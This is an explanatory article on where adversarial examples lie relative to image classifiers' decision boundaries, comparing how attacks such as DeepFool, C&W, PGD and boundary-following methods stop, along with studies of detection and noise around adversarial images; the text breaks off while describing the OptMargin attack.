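# Where adversarial examples lie relative to a neural network's decision boundary, and how many one search can yield

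## What are decision boundaries and adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically the input is a photograph, and a person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the copy. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture of a bagel that a neural network labels as a piano after a faint change to the pixels.

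The problem of adversarial examples is older than deep learning and still has no general remedy. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists work from 2004 on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. Interest grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples for every image network they studied and coined the term.

Researchers also still disagree about two more basic questions: where adversarial examples lie relative to the boundary a model has learned between classes, and whether a single search can produce many different adversarial examples or only one. Both depend on the geometry of the space of possible inputs.

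### Scores, regions and boundaries

An image file is a list of numbers, and a list of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a point in 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, usually given to networks as about 150,000 numbers each. Values normally run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, which match the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Much of the work on the geometry of adversarial examples uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its findings may not hold for larger, more varied images like those in ImageNet.

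A classifier gives such a point one score per class and labels it with the class that scores highest. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits. The network computes them layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. This function is most often the ReLU, max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A last step, the softmax, usually converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and serve as probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the highest logit determines the label.

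A neural network classifier gives each input x a logit f_i(x) for every class i. The decision region of class i is the set of inputs at which f_i(x) is larger than every other logit. The decision boundary is the surface between these regions, where two classes i and j tie for the highest logit, so f_i(x) = f_j(x). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) defines the boundary between the digits 4 and 3 as the set of images on which the score for 4 minus the score for 3 is zero. That set can also include images on which 3 and 4 tie but 9 scores much higher, which are not on the decision boundary because they lie well inside the region of 9.

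*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary without using scores. A point is on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains two points with different labels. The boundary generally has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so it is a curve in a plane and a 3,071-dimensional surface for CIFAR-10. In a ReLU network, it consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

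### How researchers measure and search for a small change

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example partly by its resemblance, to a human, to a valid input. Human judgement is hard to put into a formula, so researchers use a norm in its place, a measure of the size of the difference r between the altered input and the original. Two norms dominate:

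- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a chosen norm. A budget must be read together with its norm, because the size of the same change can differ between norms. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight brightness levels, is a change of 0.031 in L-infinity and 1.74 in L2.

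A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way, as minimizing the L2 norm of the change r such that x + r gets a chosen wrong label and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. A fixed-budget attack looks within the budget for the change that most raises the model's loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct label.

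An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "piano", and untargeted if any wrong label will do. An attacker with white-box access knows the network's structure and weights, and so can compute gradients, which measure how quickly each logit changes as each pixel changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels the network returns, sometimes with scores.

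An adversarial example made for one model sometimes fools another, which is known as transfer. How often this happens depends heavily on the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, then altered test images to fool the first network. The second network got only 5.9% of these wrong. When they enlarged the changes from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the larger size.

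The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples against a model as it learns and training it to label them correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried this on an MNIST network in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a fast one-step attack, and the error rate on that attack's examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks anyone has tried within the budget. A one-step attack is weak, so the 17.9% error rate does not imply 82.1% robust accuracy. Even a careful measurement gives only an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. NIST describes a history of published defences that worked against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

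### The distance to a flat boundary

For a linear classifier there is an exact formula for how far an input is from the boundary. Take two classes and let the gap between their logits be

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a list of weights, one per input value, w·x is the sum of the products of weights and values, and b is a constant. The boundary is the flat surface on which g is zero. The direction w is perpendicular to it, because for any two points p and q on the surface w·(p − q) = 0. Starting from x and moving along w, one arrives at x + tw, where the gap is w·x + b + t‖w‖². This is zero when t = −(w·x + b)/‖w‖². The length of the move is |t| times ‖w‖, so

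distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

For a linear classifier with boundary w·x + b = 0, the shortest path from a point x to the boundary is parallel to w and has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. No path is shorter because any change r that reaches the boundary must satisfy |w·r| = |w·x + b|, and |w·r| is at most ‖w‖ times ‖r‖. For example, if w = (6, 8), then ‖w‖ = 10, so a point with |w·x + b| = 2 lies 0.2 from the boundary.

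*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that applies this formula repeatedly to flat approximations of a network's curved boundary. It also gives the L-infinity version, which divides by the sum of the absolute weights instead of ‖w‖ because every input value can move by the full amount at once. With more than two classes, there is one such surface for each rival class, and the nearest may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, the surface for a rival that trails by 2 with a weight difference of length 5 is 0.4 away, while the surface for one that trails by 3 with a weight difference of length 15 is only 0.2 away.

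### Why a two-dimensional drawing misleads

Papers and lectures usually draw a decision boundary as a curve separating two clouds of dots, and an adversarial example as a dot just across the curve. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) calls this picture a "simplistic mental image". Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, also object that nobody knows the true shape of a deep network's boundary. Even if the boundary were perfectly flat, the drawing would misrepresent distances and proportions.

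Small changes add up when there are thousands of them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the weights have an average size a, a change of ε to each of n input values can shift a linear score by εan. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and the correct class leads by 2. With two input values, each would have to move by 100, far outside the range of a pixel. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, a change of 0.065 to each is enough, about 17 brightness levels. With ImageNet's 150,000 it takes 0.0013, a third of one level. (The comparison holds the weights fixed, and training may well produce smaller weights for larger inputs.)

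Direction also matters far more in thousands of dimensions than in two. In a plane, a random step has a fair chance of heading roughly towards the boundary. In thousands of dimensions, as Burfitt and colleagues explain, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to one another, and so to the shortest path to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random step that crosses a flat boundary typically has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest one (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). Real networks show the same contrast. Szegedy and colleagues fooled one small MNIST network on every training image with changes that averaged 0.065 per pixel, while random noise of 0.3 per pixel fooled it on 4.3% of them.

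Rarity under random sampling is poor evidence that adversarial examples sit in small, isolated spots. Suppose a ball is centred on an image, and a flat boundary passes at a tenth of the ball's radius from the centre. In two dimensions, 44% of the disc lies beyond the boundary, but in 3,072 dimensions the share is only about one in 70 million. Random samples from the ball would then almost never be adversarial, even though adversarial examples fill everything on the far side of a boundary close to the image.

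### Why adversarial examples never come singly

Logits are continuous functions of the input, so a small enough change in the image changes them only slightly. Every strictly misclassified point is therefore surrounded by other misclassified points, and a short proof gives a minimum size for this neighborhood.

The proof needs the idea of a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if |g(u) − g(v)| is at most L times the distance between u and v, for all u and v. Now let x′ be an adversarial example whose correct class is c, and let some wrong class j lead there by m:

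g(x′) = f_j(x′) − f_c(x′) = m > 0.

At any other point z the gap has fallen by at most L‖z − x′‖, so

g(z) ≥ m − L‖z − x′‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as z is less than m/L away from x′. Throughout that ball, the logit for class j is higher than the logit for the correct class, so the model misclassifies every point. If the wrong logit is higher by 2 at x′ and L is 10, the radius is at least 0.2. The ball has the full dimension of the input space because it extends from x′ in every direction. For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖, and m/L is the exact distance to the boundary.

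*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved this bound for the original image, where the correct class is ahead. In that case, the bound gives a radius within which no attack can succeed. The proof doesn't depend on the label being correct, so the bound also applies to a misclassified image. The smallest m/L over all the rival classes gives a radius within which the wrong label itself stays the same. The paper also extends the proof to ReLU networks, whose logits are continuous but not differentiable everywhere.

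The size of the guaranteed ball depends on L, and the known upper bounds on L for deep networks are often enormous. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard rule that the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, with the ReLU contributing a factor of 1. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. None is above 11, but their product is about 793,000, so a lead of 2 guarantees a radius of only about two millionths. The true ball may be vastly larger, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. A constant that holds only near the point gives a larger radius, but the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the neighbourhood where that constant holds.

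The argument still holds under the attack's budget and the limits on pixel values. If x′ lies on the edge of what the attack may do, these constraints cut off part of the ball, but the rest still has full dimension. Rounding matters more, because an image file can store only certain brightness levels. With a radius of 0.2, rounding has little effect. Starting from a stored CIFAR-10 image at the center of the ball, one can shift any or all of 2,600 values by one level and stay inside, which gives at least 2 to the power 2,600 misclassified files. A ball with a radius of two millionths contains no second file. Text, as NIST notes, is discrete, so there is no such ball for words.

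Shu and colleagues conjecture that the adversarial examples around an image fill only lower-dimensional regions with zero probability, and that the network's function is discontinuous at the edges of these regions. The continuity argument contradicts this for the kinds of network they tested, because the logits change continuously and only the label jumps at the boundary. The regions they constructed have fewer dimensions because the construction lets only some of the pixels vary. The claim about probability may still hold in a weaker form, since natural images can practically never fall in a region even if it has positive volume.

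### Pockets, regions and different failures

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples form "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that virtually every image has one nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples occur in contiguous regions, and that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point.

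*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the first idea with a classifier on the number line that labels by sign but gets every rational number wrong. Random testing would almost never find an error, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every point. The paper also raises the question of why a network would learn such a rule. A network with continuous logits cannot learn exactly this one, because every strict error is surrounded by a ball of errors and every strictly correct answer by a ball of correct ones. It could still learn a milder version, in which many small, separate patches of error lie near every image. The alternative is that the errors belong to a few large adversarial regions, each a connected set of inputs that are all adversarial examples for the same image. The proof does not show which is true, because a ball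 of radius m/L fits inside either a small patch or a large region.

A search that finds one adversarial example can trivially yield infinitely many, because every point in a small enough ball around it is also adversarial. But these points all show essentially the same failure. Someone who wants to test or repair a model needs samples that represent the different ways it fails near an image, including those that lead to other wrong labels or lie in quite different directions.

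## Where does an attack stop relative to the boundary?

How far past the boundary an adversarial example lies depends mainly on the attack's objective and stopping rule. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) describes an attack as a trade-off between a confident wrong answer and a small change. Minimum-norm attacks favour the small change, while fixed-budget attacks favour the confident wrong answer. Some attacks instead start from an input the model already gets wrong and follow the boundary towards the original image.

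A linear classifier shows the difference in numbers. Take a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, and two classes. Let the score be the correct class's logit minus the other's, so the classifier is right as long as the score is positive. Suppose that the image has a score of 0.5 and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The weights then have length 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.554, and the boundary is 0.5/0.554 = 0.90 away in L2. In L-infinity, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72, which gives a distance of 0.0163, or just over four brightness levels. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the general rule behind both divisions. Because all the weights here have the same size, both norms give the same shortest path, which shifts every value by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the score. (The example assumes that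 no pixel hits 0 or 1 on the way.)

### Attacks that minimise the change

DeepFool repeatedly steps to a flat approximation of the boundary until the label changes. In the linear example the approximation is exact, so one step of 0.90 brings the score to zero. A score of zero is only a tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final change by 2%, which takes the score to −0.01. Some overshoot is unavoidable. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) point out in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* that there is strictly no closest misclassified input, because misclassified points come arbitrarily close to the boundary.

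Szegedy and colleagues instead used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the cross-entropy loss for their chosen wrong class. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that class. It keeps falling as the input moves further into the class, so the weighting decides where the search ends. Suppose the search minimises the squared L2 length of the change plus c times the cross-entropy. In the linear example, the minimum is on the boundary when c is about 6.5. When c is 20, the minimum is 1.97 from the image, more than twice as far away as the boundary. The attack therefore has to look for the weighting that gives the smallest successful change.

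The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually called C&W, uses a loss that stops falling. In the untargeted form that Li and colleagues give, it minimises

‖r‖² + c · max(score, 0),

where r is the change and the score is the correct logit minus the highest other logit. Beyond the boundary the second term is zero, so going further only makes the first term larger. In the linear example, a weighting of c = 2 is too weak, and the search ends 0.55 from the image, where the classifier is still right. Every c above 3.26 gives the same answer, a point exactly on the boundary.

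C&W also has a confidence parameter, κ, that moves the stopping point further past the boundary. With max(score, −κ) as the second term, the loss keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ. In the linear example, the distance becomes (0.5 + κ)/0.554, so κ = 0.5 doubles it to 1.80. People raise κ because high-confidence examples are more likely to transfer to another model, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack*.

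Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved images, using their own variant of C&W on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with random target classes. The average L2 change was 0.856 at κ = 0, 1.146 at κ = 10 and 1.547 at κ = 25. Each additional 5 units of lead required a further change of between 0.13 and 0.15, so past the boundary the lead grew at a nearly constant rate, much as it does in a linear classifier. The rate was about 36 units of lead per unit of distance, about 65 times the rate in the linear example, so a large κ can correspond to a fairly short move.

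The example ends on the boundary only if the optimiser minimises the objective well. In the same experiment, standard C&W searches at κ = 0 ended an average of 3.22 from the image when they averaged 27 iterations, and 1.88 when they averaged 197. These averages don't show whether the shorter searches ended deep in the wrong class or at a more distant part of the boundary. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations return the last point of the search, even if an earlier one was better.

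### Attacks that use up a budget

In symbols, a fixed-budget attack maximises the loss L(x + r, y) over all changes r of size at most ε, where y is the correct label. Nothing in this objective refers to the boundary. The simplest version is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With a budget of 8/255, the score in the linear example falls by 30.72 × 8/255 = 0.96, from 0.5 to about −0.46. The image moves 1.74 in L2 distance, from 0.90 in front of the boundary to 0.84 past it. With a budget of 4/255, the attack fails because the score is still positive, at 0.02.

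Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind. Whenever a step goes outside the budget, the attack projects the change back to the permitted set (*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, 2026). For L-infinity, this means moving each value back to within ε of the original. With steps of 2/255, the score in the linear example goes from 0.5 to 0.26, 0.02, −0.22 and −0.46. After the fourth step, the image is at the limit of the budget, and further steps do not change it.

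PGD commonly stops either after a fixed number of steps or once the model makes a mistake. Li and colleagues describe both rules, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also describes multi-step attacks that end once they find an adversarial example. In the linear example, stopping at the first error leaves the image 0.40 past the boundary, less than half as far as running all the steps would. Readers therefore can't tell where a paper's examples lie relative to the boundary if it reports only "PGD with a budget of 8/255".

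A single fixed-budget attack also gives little information about how far away the boundary is. If it succeeds, the boundary is within ε, but if it fails, either the boundary is further away or the attack was too weak. This matters when people compare defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed.

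Adjusting the budget during the search can turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) shrinks the budget after a success, enlarges it after a failure, and keeps the smallest successful change found so far. Scionis and colleagues modified APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, in the same way and called the result APGDmin. Both attacks end close to the boundary, even though most of their method comes from PGD.

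### Attacks that follow the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's labels. A targeted run starts from a real image of the target class. Wiyatno and colleagues describe each round as a small move in a random direction followed by a small move towards the original image. The attack keeps the new point only if it is still adversarial, so the search stays on the adversarial side of the boundary and ends just past it. Ten runs on one image ended at two different minima, at similar distances from the original.

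HopSkipJump also uses only labels, but it gets more information from each round. It bisects the line between a misclassified point and the original image until it reaches the boundary. It then queries labels at random points nearby to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, steps in that direction farther into the wrong class, and bisects again. The result lies just past the boundary, at a distance that depends on the bisection's tolerance.

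An attack can easily reach the boundary but has difficulty finding the point on it nearest the image. *ADBA* (2024) treats this as a search for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the image. In the linear example, a direction at an angle θ to the shortest path meets the boundary at a distance of 0.90/cos θ. At 60 degrees that distance is 1.80, twice the minimum, although the point lies exactly on the boundary.

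*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) combined this approach with gradients. The attack starts from the nearest available image that the model puts in another class, and finds the boundary with up to ten bisection steps. It then repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that brings the point closest to the original image. Each step has a maximum length, and must keep the pixels valid and the point on a flat approximation of the boundary. In the linear example this approximation is exact, so one sufficiently long step would reach the nearest point.

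Starting far from the original image helps because gradients near the boundary tend to be informative, while those near the original image may not be. Some defences make the gradients around natural images useless without moving the boundary much, which is known as gradient masking. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, Brendel and colleagues needed a median L2 change of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for C&W and 1.59 for DDN, another minimum-norm attack. Their gain over C&W was much smaller on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model (0.72 against 0.75) and an undefended ImageNet network (0.13 against 0.14). They tuned the settings of every attack, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the large gap on MNIST.

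### Examples pushed far past the boundary

An attack that keeps raising one logit can continue long after the label has changed. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, call the results over-optimised adversarial examples. They altered a picture of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, labelled it "radio", then kept raising the "radio" logit. Three versions of the picture reached logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. The attack did not limit the size of the change to the picture, and a small limit might rule out such extreme logits.

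The softmax probability was 1 for all three pictures. With two classes, a logit lead of u gives the winner a probability of 1/(1 + e^−u), and in single-precision arithmetic a lead of 18 rounds to exactly 1. Beyond that point, the probability doesn't show how far the attack has gone. The probability can also stay low when an attack has gone far. Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together, and the winner's probability stayed at about 0.6 while both logits rose far above all the others. Such an image may be close to the boundary between the two wrong classes but far past the boundary of the correct class.

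Extreme logits are easy to detect. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a threshold for each class from the logits of correctly classified training images:

threshold = Q3 + k · (Q3 − Q1),

where Q1 and Q3 are the values below which 25% and 75% of these logits fall. If they are 10 and 14, for instance, and k is 3, the threshold is 26, and the detector flags any image with a higher winning logit. With k = 3, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the five networks tested. Avoiding false alarms altogether took a k of between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network.

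To measure how much such a threshold catches, they generated 5,000 adversarial examples per dataset and found the highest logit that an attack reached for each class. The share of the range from zero to that logit that lies above the threshold averaged 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% for three ImageNet networks. These figures measure a share of the logit range, not the share of examples caught, although the paper presents them as approximate detection rates. If an attack can reach a logit of 1,000 and the threshold is 100, the measure is 90%, even if nearly all the examples that attackers use have logits below 100. An example that stops at the boundary will normally have an ordinary logit and pass. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the threshold can add a constraint that keeps the logits below it, and recommends the threshold only as a first filter that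 takes little computation.

### The closest flip point

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured how much closer to an image the boundary can be than the example a loss-maximising search returns. They call a point on the boundary a flip point. To find the closest one, they minimised the distance to the image while requiring that two classes have equal softmax outputs and that no other class have a higher one. Their network had 12 hidden layers and told ships from planes in CIFAR-10 with 84% test accuracy. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, a compressed description of each image, instead of the pixels. Because the minimisation problem can have several local minima, they ran several optimisers. The results almost always agreed, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the flip points were the closest.

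For one image, the closest flip point was 0.178 away in L2. A search that minimised the loss for the wrong label within a budget of 0.5 returned an adversarial example 0.494 away. The directions to these two points differed by only 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat, a line at that angle would cross it at 0.18, so nearly all the extra distance would lie past the boundary. This network's boundary is strongly curved, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary confirmed that the line to the adversarial example crosses it long before 0.494. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so no adversarial example exists for it within a budget of 0.5.

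They conclude that the loss-based search underestimates how vulnerable the model is. That is right if the length of the change is the measure of robustness. But the search met its objective, which was to find the worst error within 0.5, and that error was near the limit.

On the same network, a single flat approximation of the boundary underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some more distant images. This error is why DeepFool repeats its step. The approximation gave a much more accurate direction than distance. Moving along the gradient until the label changed gave distances averaging 1.06 times that of the closest flip point, although for 7% of the images the line left the set of valid images before the label changed.

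### On the boundary or beyond it?

Much of the disagreement about where adversarial examples lie arises because researchers use different attacks. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, write that adversarial examples "could be considered as points sampled from the boundary". For a classifier with two classes, they define an adversarial example as an input for which the classifier outputs about 0.5. To find one, they take a training image from each class and test points along the line between them in steps of 1/256. By construction, the result is next to the boundary, but it may be on either side. If the two images are photographs of a cat and a dog, it looks like a mixture of them. Most researchers wouldn't call it an adversarial example, because it isn't close to either photograph.

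Ozbulak and colleagues, by contrast, write that each step of an iterative attack moves the example farther from the boundary. This is also correct for the attacks they studied, which maximise the score of a target class. Neither description holds for adversarial examples in general, and studying the boundary's shape requires different examples from studying confident errors.

The perturbation budget limits how far beyond the boundary an adversarial example can be. The straight line from the original image to the example must cross the boundary, so the example can't be further from the boundary than it is from the image. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its L2 distance from the boundary is at most 1.74. An example can have a very large logit and still be close to the boundary if the logits rise steeply.

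### How close the best attacks come to the true minimum

As of 2026, no single minimum-norm attack is best for every norm. Scionis and colleagues ran seven of them, with random restarts and different target classes, on 30 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They then built the most effective combination for a given number of passes through the model, using 17 of the models to select it and the other 13 to test it. Their results also cover the L0 norm, which counts the changed values, and the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

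| Norm | Attacks that carry most of the best combination |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, with smaller shares for PDPGD and FMN |
| L1 | APGDmin |
| L2 | PDGD, with ALMA and APGDmin |
| L-infinity | APGDmin and PDPGD, with one run of FMN |

PDGD, PDPGD and ALMA treat the change of label as a constraint and adjust its weight during the search, so the user doesn't have to search separately for c, as C&W requires. The older attacks remain useful as parts of AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD, a black-box attack, and the minimum-norm attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). At its usual L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger than the new combination on the test models, lowering robust accuracy by 0.2 percentage points more on average. In L2, the new combination was stronger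 by 1.5 points.

With 12,000 passes, the combinations scored about 99% to 99.6% on an index that compares them with the smallest change found by any attack in the pool. The index is based on the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, so a score of 99.6% can correspond to distances that are more than 0.4% above the best. For example, if a model classifies every unaltered image correctly, and the best-known distances average 1 and go up to 4, a score of 99.6% corresponds to an average distance of 1.012, which is 1.2% above the best. More importantly, Scionis and colleagues compare attacks only with other attacks, so the index doesn't show whether every attack in the pool misses a closer part of the boundary.

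Finding the true minimum distance is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) computed it for networks small enough for an exact solver, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and compared it with the best result from a pool of seven simple attacks, including DeepFool, C&W, PGD and random noise. The pool's L-infinity distances were on average 4.09% too large on MNIST and 2.21% too large on CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than one brightness level.

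That is very close, but the networks were small and, with standard training, classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples because the solver couldn't establish the exact minimum. These examples may have been harder for the attacks too.

Errors can be much bigger on larger networks. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of input space, and the smallest change that alters the classification is easy to compute within one region. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, used this to search 400 to 500 regions per starting point, moving to new regions near the best point so far. They applied the method to networks with up to 2.8 million neurons. It showed that PGD, DeepFool and C&W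 had overestimated the L2 robustness of some adversarially trained models by a large margin. Searching every region would give the exact minimum, but networks of this size have far too many regions, so the smallest distance found is only an upper bound on the true one.

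## What surrounds an adversarial example?

The distance from an adversarial example to the decision boundary is measured only in the direction where the boundary is closest. When that distance is small, the boundary may still be far away in other directions, or it may be close in those too. To find out, researchers move away from the example in many random directions and record where the label changes and to which class.

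A flat boundary gives a baseline for these measurements. Suppose that an adversarial example lies at depth d past a flat boundary. Half of all directions lead further into the wrong class and never cross back. The other half do cross, but mostly at a shallow angle, so in a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions the median distance to the boundary along them is about 82d. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. This moves the example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ, so the example keeps its wrong label with probability

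P = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since Φ(0) is one half, noise sends at most half of the noisy copies back across a flat boundary. If clearly more than half return, the boundary must bend around the example.

### Random noise around adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, an ImageNet network from 2013. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with an attack much like that of Szegedy and colleagues. They then made 100 noisy copies of each image at each noise level and recorded the labels the classifier gave them. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the attack's change.

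Moving every noisy copy of an adversarial image out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the change that had produced the image. The paper concludes that adversarial images are not isolated points. The correctly classified originals tolerated much more noise than the adversarial images did.

The first result is weaker evidence about the size of the adversarial regions than it seems. OverFeat takes 146,523 numbers as input, so noise as long as the attack's change typically moves an image towards a flat boundary by only 1/383 of that length. If an adversarial example lay past the boundary by 1% of the length of the attack's change, it would be nearly four standard deviations of that movement from the boundary, and 99.99% of its noisy copies would keep the wrong label.

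With noise as strong as the attack's change, either all 100 copies kept the label or all of them lost it for almost every ImageNet image. If the boundary were flat, about half or more of the copies should keep the label, so the boundary was probably bent around some of the adversarial images. On MNIST, the share of copies that kept the label varied much more gradually from image to image.

Even a low error rate under noise can mean the boundary is close. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when σ is 0.1. The noise has a typical L2 length of 5.5, but a flat boundary that produces this error rate would be only 0.23 from the image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) goes further and argues that adversarial examples and errors under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon.

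### Distances in a thousand directions

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, looked further out and tracked each direction separately. They followed 1,000 random, mutually perpendicular directions from each CIFAR-10 input. On MNIST they followed 784 such directions both forwards and backwards, 1,568 in all. They moved outwards in fixed steps until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new class.

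Distance here is the root mean square (RMS), which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of input values. The steps were 0.02 on MNIST and two brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Steps of this size can skip a thin region of another class, so some of the recorded distances may be too long.

Low-confidence C&W examples, which stop at the boundary, were close to the original class in nearly every direction. In one typical case, the network classified an altered CIFAR-10 image of a deer as a horse, but most short moves from that image changed the classification back to deer. If the boundary were flat, only half the directions would lead back to the original class, so the wrong class must form something like a narrow bulge or spike around such an example.

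Natural images were farther from the decision boundary than low-confidence adversarial examples, and their neighbouring classes were more mixed, although the difference in mixture was smaller on CIFAR-10. FGSM examples, which usually overshoot the boundary, resembled natural images more closely than the low-confidence examples did, but were still less stable than natural images under random noise.

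Region classification, a defence that Cao and Gong proposed in 2017, relies on this pattern. It classifies many random points from a small hypercube around the input and takes the majority label. He and colleagues used 100 points, varying each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 5.1 levels on CIFAR-10. The vote restored the correct label for 95% of low-confidence adversarial examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Near a flat boundary, it would do so at most about half the time.

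This doesn't contradict Tabacof and Valle, because the noise here was stronger relative to the attack. On MNIST, the points in the hypercube were typically 2.4 times as far from the adversarial example as the original image was, and on CIFAR-10 they were 3.6 times as far. An example can keep its wrong label under noise as large as the attack's change but lose it under noise a few times larger.

### OptMargin, an attack that leaves room on all sides

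He and colleagues then designed an attack, OptMargin, to defeat the vote. It fools 20 shifted copies of the model at once by minimising

‖r‖² + c · [max(s(x + r + v₁), 0) + … + max(s(x + r + v₂₀), 0)],

where r is the change to the image x, and s is the score from C&W, the correct logit minus the highest other logit. The first 19 shifts, v₁ to v₁₉, are random vectors of equal length, perpendicular to one another and fixed throughout the search. The last shift, v₂₀, is zero, so the unshifted example must fool the model too. As in C&W with κ at zero, each term stops falling once its copy is wrong.

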